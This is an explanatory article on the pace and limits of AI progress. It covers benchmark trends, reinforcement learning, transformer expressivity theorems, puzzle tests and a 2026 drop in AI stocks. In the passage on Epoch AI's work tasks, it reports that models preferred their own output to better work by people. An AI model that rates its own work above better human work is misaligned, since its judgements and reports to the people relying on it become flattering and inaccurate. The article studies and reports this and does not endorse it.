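The pace changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has since risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training. Adding 14 points a year to o1-mini's September 2024 score of 137 gives about 167 for November 2026. The record of 174 is well above that, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, confirm that it beat the earlier trend for reasoning models.

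Whether this graph shows a straight line depends partly on how Epoch AI built the scale. The equation assumes that a ten-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the scale, which nobody can check directly. Measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, offer some support. When the index came out, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate. At that rate, 14 points a year is nearly three doublings.

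The index's larger weakness is its inputs. Epoch AI can use only tests that produce a score between 0 and 1, and developers can train their models with popular tests in mind. A single number also hides uneven abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives the model 170 for mathematics but 164 for software.

Test scores may also be a poor guide to performance in ordinary work. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own staff's jobs and marked the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra's average mark was 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2's. One employer's tasks are a narrow sample, but a gap that large between models with similar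 index scores is a good reason not to treat the index as a measure of usefulness.

### The slowdown reports of 2024

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that the largest developers were getting less than they had hoped from bigger models. According to The Information, OpenAI's next model, known internally as Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded online that "there is no wall".

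Two years later OpenAI published figures relevant to the dispute. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of the company's models after pretraining, measured on some of its own code. Code is more predictable than prose, so these losses are lower than Chinchilla's and cannot be compared with them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (November 2026), Mowshowitz observes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. The exception was Orion, released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, which had a loss of about 0.88.

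The reporters were largely right about pretraining at OpenAI, but readers who concluded that the models would stop improving were wrong. GPT-4.5 scored 138 on the index, but o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason, had already scored 143 with a loss close to GPT-4's.

Pretraining then began to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's data for METR and finds a break in February 2026. Loss was falling by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

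The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of this curve comes partly from how OpenAI made the measurements, and the company acknowledges that the test set is small. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so if nobody corrected for the change, it could have hidden some progress in the flat years. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact.

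Sutskever gave the best-known argument for an end to pretraining in December 2024, at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Vancouver. He said that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end", because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel. In the Chinchilla formula, this means that D, the amount of training data, stops growing, so the loss cannot fall below a certain level however large the model becomes.

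Sutskever's forecast is harder to judge than the press reports are. Loss fell quickly in 2026, which seems to count against it. But "as we know it" does not rule out pretraining with new methods or model-written text, and he mentioned artificial data in the same talk as one way forward. He also expected developers to use more computing at answer time, and they did.

### The AAAI survey and GPT-5

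In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), whose 1984 conference had hosted the panel on a coming AI winter, published a report on the future of the field. It included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of those who answered, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental tasks.

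The survey did not ask whether progress was about to stall, though newspapers often cited it as a prediction that it was. A respondent could expect models to improve every year for decades and still doubt that they would ever become generally intelligent. The phrase "current approaches" is also vague. Someone who pictured GPT-4 with more parameters might have answered differently from someone who included the reasoning models of the previous six months. The result is good evidence that most specialists thought AI needed new ideas, but it provides little evidence about how soon those ideas would come or how different they would have to be.

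OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate, but many users were disappointed. A fault on the first day sent questions to weaker versions of the model. People who missed the friendlier GPT-4o persuaded OpenAI to bring it back. Marcus called GPT-5 overdue and overhyped. *The New Yorker* published an article about what would happen if AI did not get much better than it already was.

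The index helps explain the reaction. GPT-5 scored 150, which was 21 points above GPT-4o but only two and a half points above o3-pro, released in June. OpenAI had already released most of the improvement in stages, so people who followed the field closely saw a small step. The many people who had used only the free version of ChatGPT got a much better model, but often noticed its manner first.

| Date | Event | Best score then | Best score a year later |
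|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Press reports of a slowdown | 137 | 150 |
| December 2024 | Sutskever's talk | 137 | 155 |
| August 2025 | Release of GPT-5 | 150 | 162 |

### Where the gains came from

Since 2024 much of the improvement has come from a second stage of training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It works roughly like this:

1. Give the model a problem, such as a competition question with a whole-number answer or a program that must pass certain tests.
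2. Have the model write many attempts, each with its own chain of thought.
3. Let a program check the answers.
4. Adjust the weights so that the successful attempts become more probable and the failures less so.
5. Repeat with other problems.

If 5 of a model's first 100 attempts succeed, the model learns from those 5, and perhaps 10 of the next 100 succeed. Nobody has to write out example solutions, and the supply of training material no longer depends on what people have put on the internet.

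The Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear demonstration in January 2025. It applied this kind of training to its DeepSeek-V3 base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, and the model's share of correct answers on the 2024 problems of a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek's finished reasoning model, R1, also started from the V3 base model. R1 scores 140 on the index, compared with 133 for the ordinary version of V3, which was released less than a month before R1.

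Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss after pretraining does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training. In his example, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index similar to Epoch AI's. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites GPT-4o and o3, which also had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference.

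Researchers dispute what reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that a base model allowed hundreds of attempts at each problem solved at least as many problems as the version trained further with reinforcement learning. On that view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally, and its gains should end once the model does them every time. Pretraining would set that limit, so better pretraining would raise it. The gains could still be large, since a model that finds a proof once in 500 attempts is not much use to someone who has to read all 500.

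Developers also use more computing power when the model answers. A model can write a longer chain of thought, or make several attempts and choose among them. DeepSeek's 71.0% rose to 86.7% when the model answered each question 64 times and the researchers took the most common answer. Repeated attempts help more when a reliable checker can identify a correct answer. If a model succeeds 30% of the time, the probability of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, and the checker will identify it. This helps explain why models have improved so quickly at programming and mathematics.

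Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern. Progress on three of its four measures sped up when reasoning models arrived, and all three were concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though there was only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that models may not have improved as quickly on tasks whose answers are hard to check. It also notes that the effects of reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and more computing at answer time are difficult to separate because all three arrived within a few months.

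The third source of progress is more efficient algorithms. Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations one year would take fewer than 3 × 10²⁴ two years later. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is at most about 170 times what Chinchilla used. Under the 2022 formula, using 170 times as much computing cuts the reducible loss by only a little more than half. A forecast based only on how much computing these models would use would therefore have badly underestimated them.

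Even so, Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments.

### What the sceptics now argue

Marcus replies that these gains support him. In July 2025 he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs and which he had recommended for years. Both models did much better when they could write and run code. Grok 4 scored about 25% on a very hard exam without tools and about 39% with them. Code interpreters and proof checkers are symbolic programs that follow explicit rules, so on this view developers got past the wall by adding what Marcus had said was missing.

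Marcus has a good case against anyone who claimed that larger models and more text would be enough. OpenAI spent heavily on a larger model, GPT-4.5, and models with more reasoning training immediately overtook it. The flat stretch in OpenAI's loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 also supports his case. He had also been consistent, since his 2018 paper recommended supplementing deep learning rather than abandoning it.

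The case is weaker as a defence of the predicted wall. Grok 4's tools included web search, so not all of its gain came from symbolic computation. DeepSeek's model improved from 15.6% to 71.0% by writing its reasoning in ordinary text, with no tools when it answered. Where a proof checker is used, the neural network still has to find the proof. Expert systems also had reliable rules, but people had to supply every one. In the new combination the network writes the program itself, so most of what is new is still learned by a network. Counting any system that includes a network and a conventional program as a vindication would also make the prediction very hard to disprove, since every chatbot runs inside ordinary software.

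Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton make different criticisms. LeCun, who built the digit-reading networks at Bell Labs, left Meta to found a company that works on learning from video and other sensory data. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that large language models are a dead end for reaching superintelligence. He argues that text contains too little information about the physical world for a system to learn how it works. The index provides little evidence for or against this, because answering exam questions and writing software do not require a machine to handle objects.

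Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is a surprising critic of language models because supporters of scaling often quote his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. In it, he argued that "general methods that leverage computation" beat methods built on human knowledge in the long run. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models learn to imitate what people would say instead of learning from the results of their own actions. He expects systems that learn continually from their own experience to replace them. Training on problems with checkable answers partly meets this description, since the model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, but the developer chooses the problems and normally stops the training before people use the model.

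LeCun and Sutton predict that some other kind of system will go further than language models, which could be true even if language models keep improving on existing tests. Testing their prediction requires building such a system and comparing the two. Marcus's prediction of a wall was about deep learning itself, and eight years of results on the tasks the index covers are evidence against it.

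## Theorems and tests said to show what language models cannot do

Some researchers have gone beyond forecasts and tried to show that language models cannot do particular tasks. A few have used proofs, which are the closest modern counterpart to those in *Perceptrons* and use the same example, parity. Others have used tests, such as puzzles of increasing length or riddles with a word changed. The proofs are sound, but most apply to a transformer that has to answer without first writing out intermediate steps.

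### A fixed number of layers per token

A transformer writes one token at a time. For each token, it runs the text so far through all its layers once, in what is called a forward pass. Each layer processes every position in the text at the same time, and each position can draw only on results from the layer below. In a model with 80 layers, a result can therefore pass through at most 80 layers before the model chooses a token. A longer prompt adds parallel work, but neither a longer prompt nor a harder question adds layers.

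The recurrent networks of the 1990s took more steps over a longer text, but they were slow to train because each step had to wait for the one before. Transformers avoid this wait, which is a large part of why developers could train them on so much text. But in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) suspect that any design as easy to run in parallel will have similar limits, and they call this a potential weakness of scaling.

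### What one pass cannot do

Soft attention is the name for a transformer's usual way of blending in information from every position in proportion to the match. Theorists often study a simpler version called hard attention, in which the network takes information only from the position with the highest score. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer with hard attention and a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity for long inputs. The proof, in outline, has three steps:

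1. Fix a small fraction of the input bits at values that attract the highest scores in the first layer. The first layer then ignores nearly all the bits that are still free.
2. Do the same for each later layer. Most of the bits are still free at the end, but the output depends on only a few of them, and this number does not grow with the length of the input.
3. In a long enough input, some free bit therefore has no effect on the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the network's answer, so the network must be wrong in one of the two cases.

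The argument resembles Minsky and Papert's, since in both the answer depends on too few points. But language models use soft attention, and Hahn proved a much weaker limit for it. Changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the network's output by at most a constant divided by n, so its predictions must become less confident as inputs get longer, though they could all still be correct by a tiny margin. Hahn noted that proving equally strong limits for soft attention would settle a major open problem in computer science.

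Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem does cover soft attention. They assumed that the number of binary digits used for each value inside the network grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. They proved that a threshold circuit with a fixed number of layers can reproduce anything such a transformer computes in one pass. Each unit in a threshold circuit counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number, much as Rosenblatt's units did. TC⁰ is the class of problems that these circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of units that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extended the result to precision far beyond what anyone uses in practice.

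So no transformer can solve a problem outside TC⁰ in one pass, however large it is or however long its developers train it. But nobody has proved which everyday problems are outside TC⁰. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still an open question whether TC⁰ is the same as P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. If the two classes differ, a transformer cannot solve every system of linear equations in one pass. Other results also assume that TC⁰ differs from a larger class, in this case NC¹, whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. If that is true, a transformer cannot in one pass follow every machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads.

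Most specialists believe both assumptions, but Minsky and Papert's proofs needed no such assumptions, and neither do a few newer results. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues were the first to prove limits on multi-layer transformers without relying on an unproved assumption, in 2024.

The theorems also apply only to inputs that are "large enough", as Merrill and Sabharwal stress. If the assumptions hold, transformers are limited in what they can represent, but a transformer might still solve every system of equations that anyone is likely to type into it and fail only on larger ones.

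### Parity in one pass

Parity is not one of the doubtful cases. It lies inside TC⁰, because a network with one hidden unit for each possible count can compute it. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, went further and constructed a two-layer transformer with soft attention that computes parity for inputs of any length. Given the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, it works roughly like this:

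1. The first layer averages the bits, which gives every position the information that five of them are 1.
2. The units at each position compare this count with the position's own number. Only position 5 matches.
3. The second layer checks whether the matching position is odd or even. Five is odd, so the output is above one half.

Chiang and Cholak's transformer made no mistakes when they tested it on strings of up to 1,000 bits. As Hahn had predicted, though, its output for long strings can be very close to the cutoff between odd and even. Any output above 0.5 counts as odd, and the simplest version of the transformer outputs at most 0.5000005 for a string of about 1,000 bits with an odd number of 1s.

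They then tried to train a transformer with the same number of layers to do the task, but every attempt failed across many different settings, so the ceiling for parity in one pass is a limit of training. Training fails because the count in their construction depends on a weight that should be exactly 1. If the weight is 1.01, a string with 100 ones produces a count of 101, which has the opposite parity. The error therefore rises and falls rapidly as the weight changes, which gives little guidance to a training method that makes small corrections to reduce the error. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers have had the same trouble with long inputs.

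A one-layer transformer is also limited in what it can represent. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) proves this without relying on any unproved assumption. The proof uses average sensitivity, which is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all possible inputs. For the parity of 101 bits it is 101, because flipping any bit changes the answer. For a majority vote among 101 bits it is only about 8, because a single vote matters only when the result is nearly tied. The average sensitivity of anything a one-layer transformer computes grows at most roughly with the square root of the input's length, which is too slow for parity.

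Two layers are therefore the minimum, just as a perceptron needs a second layer to compute exclusive-or. Chiang and Cholak's version relied on unusual features, such as giving each position the length of the whole input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues also constructed a four-layer transformer without these features.

### Writing the steps down

A model that may write before it answers can compute parity much more easily. It goes through the bits in order and writes down whether the number of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the same eight bits:

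| Step | Next bit | Parity before | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each new token is the exclusive-or of the previous token and one bit of the input, and the last token is the answer. The model makes eight passes through its layers instead of one, and each pass uses the result written by the previous one. A chain of thought therefore adds computation, and its text serves as the model's memory between passes.

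A chain of thought also makes parity much easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that, under certain conditions, training finds the right weights for a one-layer transformer that works through intermediate steps. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, derived an upper bound on a trained transformer's error on new examples of parity. The bound grows in proportion to input length with a chain of thought and exponentially without one. However, it assumes an idealised training method that finds settings at least as stable as the ones they constructed by hand.

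In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much the written steps add, in general, to what a transformer can compute. The table gives their main results for an input of n tokens.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Slightly more at best |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can, including parity |
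| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the results in the last two rows, they showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each token the transformer writes records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get that position, finds the last time the machine was there and looks up what it wrote. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, similarly proved that T written steps are enough to imitate any circuit with T units.

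These theorems show that enough steps remove a single pass's limit of representation for any problem in P, but they guarantee only that suitable weights exist. The proofs also use an idealised form of attention, and the number of steps can be enormous, so computing resources become a limit. One of Merrill and Sabharwal's examples is deciding whether a chain of one-way links connects two points in a network. Their method needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length, or about 100 million tokens for an input of 10,000.

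The model also cannot always shorten its chain. Amiri and colleagues proved that, with hard attention, the chain for parity must grow in proportion to the input's length, so a chain that simply records the running parity is close to the shortest possible. When they trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits, the models still succeeded if the chain recorded only every second or third step, but not if it skipped many more.

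### Erasing the chain

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory with a harder problem than parity. The model has to work out which of 60 possible orientations an object ends up in after a list of rotations. The order of the rotations matters, so the model cannot just count how many of each kind are in the list. A random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

Small transformers that He and colleagues trained to write the orientation after each rotation were right every time, on lists of up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. They also trained transformers to answer without writing anything, and measured how far along the list these could keep track:

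| Layers | Rotations tracked in one pass |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 8 |
| 4 | About 30 |
| 8 | About 110 |

The limit is easy to see in small networks, and adding layers raises the input length at which it appears. The proof that no fixed number of layers can handle every input length still depends on the assumption that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, because this problem is as hard as any in NC¹.

Large general-purpose models did much worse. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was right 62% of the time on lists of four rotations and 29% of the time on lists of eight, even with its full chain of thought. Tiny transformers had solved far longer lists, so transformers can represent a solution. Qwen's failure looks like a limit of training, since nobody had trained it specifically for this task.

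He and colleagues also erased the chains of thought of four open models on mathematics tests, which lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the chain usually contains the answer, so erasing it removes the result along with the working. Shuffling the chain's sentences made almost no difference, presumably because the model could still find the one that stated the answer. The experiment confirms that the models work out their answers in the chain, but nobody knows how well a model trained to answer these questions in one pass could do.

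*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites Zayne Sprague and colleagues, who analyzed more than 100 papers and found that a chain of thought helps mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. On questions of common sense or factual knowledge, it made little difference or made the answers worse. One would expect this from the theory, since recalling a fact does not take many steps that depend on each other.

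### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested whether reasoning models could keep solving puzzles as the puzzles got longer. The best-known puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

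The models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did well with a few disks but failed completely with ten. Near the point of failure they began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Telling them how to solve the puzzle made little difference. The Apple team concluded that these models have a fundamental limit on how far their reasoning scales, and Marcus asked whether the result was "a knockout blow" for language models.

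The following table shows how demanding the test becomes if each move takes ten tokens and the model gets 99.9% of its moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Practically zero |

Alex Lawsen made two main objections in a reply that listed Claude Opus as a co-author. The first was that long solutions did not fit within the models' output limit, and some outputs included a note that the model was stopping to save space. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one. His second objection was that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The rules make it impossible to get everyone across with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test counted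 every answer to these puzzles as a failure.

Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained errors, but it was right about the impossible puzzles. Its point about length explains only part of the results. The Apple team allowed about 64,000 tokens, which is too few for a Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks but should be plenty for one with ten. In July 2025 a Spanish team repeated the experiments and reported the results in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When given only solvable river crossings, models succeeded with more than 100 pairs. They still began to fail on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

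In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues, mostly at the company Cognizant, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. They asked a small language model for one move at a time. Several copies of the model proposed each move, and the system accepted a proposal once it led by enough votes. The result shows that the length of the task was not a barrier in principle, but not that a model could have organised the work itself, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps.

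With 15 disks, the models in Apple's test failed because of a limit of resources, as the answer was too long to fit in their output. With eight or ten disks, the failures were more likely due to a limit of training, since the models made occasional mistakes or gave up early. None of the experiments points to a limit of representation.

### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, designed a test in 2019 that people would find easy but nobody could pass by memorising. Each task in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as keeping only the largest shape, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule. Chollet wrote at the time that no existing machine-learning method, including deep learning, seemed able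 to tackle the test.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first public competition | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76%, or 88% with 172 times the computing |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Early 2025 | o3 | About 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
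| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at launch | Below 1% |

For five years the first version of ARC-AGI looked like good evidence of a ceiling. GPT-3 and GPT-4o both did badly despite their very different sizes, and the winner of the 2020 competition was a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Then o3 reached 76%. OpenAI had trained it on some of the public example tasks, though the test used different ones, and the higher score was very expensive. The improvement came from training in reasoning and more computation at answer time, so the earlier ceiling was due to limits in both training and resources.

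The second version has harder rules, and the average person who tried it solved about 60% of the tasks. Models passed that score within about a year of its release.

The third version replaces the grids with small video games that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the aim as well as the rules. People can finish every game, but the best models scored below 1% when the test came out. Scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, so a model can finish a level and still get a low mark. The launch scores predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 and are a poor guide to what current models can do. The scores also don't show why a model failed. It might explore badly, lose track of what it has tried or misread the screen, and these problems could have different remedies.

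Chollet's organisation kept the old versions of the test and their scores, so anyone can see how much machines have improved. That record sets the series apart from the AI effect, which it might resemble because a harder test is ready whenever machines pass the last one. Chollet's 2019 remark was also about the methods of the time, and it was right about them.

### Six altered riddles

The Monty Hall problem is a puzzle about a game show. A contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch to the remaining door. The contestant should switch, because the first choice is right only one time in three, and whenever it is wrong the car is behind the remaining door.

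Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (Communications of the ACM, January 2025) includes six variations of the Monty Hall problem, each with a word or two changed so that switching doors no longer helps. ChatGPT solved the original problem correctly but recommended switching in all six variations.

| Change | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| The host offers the open door, which has a goat behind it | Stay |
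| The host's door reveals the car | It makes no difference, because only goats are left |
| All three doors hide goats | It makes no difference |
| One door hides a goat and two hide cars | It makes no difference, because both closed doors hide cars |
| The contestant wants a goat | Stay |
| There are only two doors, and the host's has a goat | Stay, because the car is certainly behind the first door |

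In the last case, ChatGPT advised the contestant to give up a certain win for a certain loss. Haigh concluded that it was "just faking it", repeating the explanation of a famous puzzle without following the question. His conclusion is fair for the model he tested, because six errors in the same direction are unlikely to be chance.

It is much harder to say what the errors imply about other models. Haigh names only "ChatGPT", without a version, and reports no retest with another model. He treats events of mid-2024 as recent, so he probably used a model from before the first reasoning models came out that September. A retest would need new variations, since the column may be in a newer model's training data.

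The model probably failed because it had seen the standard puzzle so often in training that the familiar wording outweighed the changes, which would be a limit of training. A limit of representation is very unlikely, since the riddles take only a few steps to solve.

### Weaknesses measured in November 2026

Google researchers tested newer models on similarly easy material in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026). Its 544 questions are simple for people, and the team built them from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variations of the same question.

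Small error rates add up when a model must be right several times in a row. If it has an independent 97% chance of being right each time, its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or 86%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and a model tends to fail repeatedly on the same questions. A model that sometimes answers a question correctly has weights that can produce the answer, so its inconsistency is mostly a limit of training. The developer or user can reduce the inconsistency by taking a vote among several attempts, though this takes more computing.

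The exam's other main finding is that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text. The network may lose fine detail when it converts a picture into lists of numbers. Later reasoning could not recover that detail, and the remedy would be a different design, so this would be a limit of representation. Or the models may have had too little practice with pictures that require careful looking, which would be a limit of training or of data. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right, but a researcher could check by testing whether the fine detail is still present in the numbers that the network passes on.

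The tasks from Epoch AI's own work were much longer, and no model met Epoch's standard for employees on them, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That last weakness could help explain the others, because a model that cannot recognise better work is less likely to revise its own. It also fits recent progress, which has been fastest where a program can check the answers. No program can check whether a research finding is important, so developers cannot easily train models to judge importance. This suggests a limit of training, but Epoch AI measured only results, so its test cannot rule out that the models needed more time, more background information about the organisation's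 work or a different design.

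## The fall in AI share prices in 2026

AI share prices fell steeply in October and November 2026, while the models were improving quickly. Shares in Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, fell 14% on 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Investors had several reasons to sell, but few concerned what the models could do.

### The comparison with 2000

*Has the AI Bubble Already Burst?* (Mackintosh, 2026), a Wall Street Journal column, compares the share prices of seven technology companies in 2026 with those of the same companies in 2000, when the dot-com bubble in internet shares burst. The table shows how far each company's shares fell from their high to the end of 2000, and from their high to about 20 November 2026.

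| Company | Fall in 2000 | Fall in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | 60% | 64% |
| Oracle | 37% | 60% |
| Cisco | 52% | 30% |
| Micron | 63% | 53% |
| Qualcomm | 54% | 42% |
| Seagate | 37% | 60% |
| Nvidia | 62% | 48% |

The median fall was 54% in 2000 and 53% in 2026. In both years investors also moved money into safer industries, which limited the fall in the market as a whole. In 2000 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell almost 15% from its high, and in 2026 it fell 12%.

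The list makes the two years look more alike than they were, because Mackintosh chose companies that still exist. Including the many internet companies that went bankrupt after 2000 would have lowered the earlier figures. He also points out that the dot-com crash led to a recession and a second deep fall in 2001, and nobody yet knows whether the 2026 fall will do the same. By October 2002 the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, had fallen nearly 80% from its peak. Internet use still grew every year during that crash, so even a very large fall in share prices is poor evidence that a technology has stopped advancing.

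### Six weeks of falls and a partial recovery

Nvidia's shares peaked on 6 October. At the end of the month, several large companies published disappointing results (Lang and Uberti, 2026, *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*). Shares in Alphabet, Google's owner, fell 13% in a day and Intel's fell 29% the next day, the worst day on record for each. In early November, the S&P 500 fell 4.4% after voters in the American midterm elections backed limits on data centres (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*).

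Shares in companies that rent out computing power fell furthest. 金融界's *AI股崩盘只是开始？* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site, says that by 17 November Oracle was about 65% below its 2025 high and CoreWeave was down more than 73%. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that by 20 November Nvidia had lost 47.5% of its value since its peak, or more than $2.5 trillion. The Nasdaq had fallen 17.9% over the same six weeks.

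Anthropic held its initial public offering (IPO) while AI share prices were falling. It was the first developer of leading AI models to go public, and it raised $93.5 billion, the most any company has raised in an IPO, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026). The shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on 19 November and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. They closed at $88.91 the next day and at $81.91 on 24 November, after a low of $75.61 (Faridi, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*, 2026).

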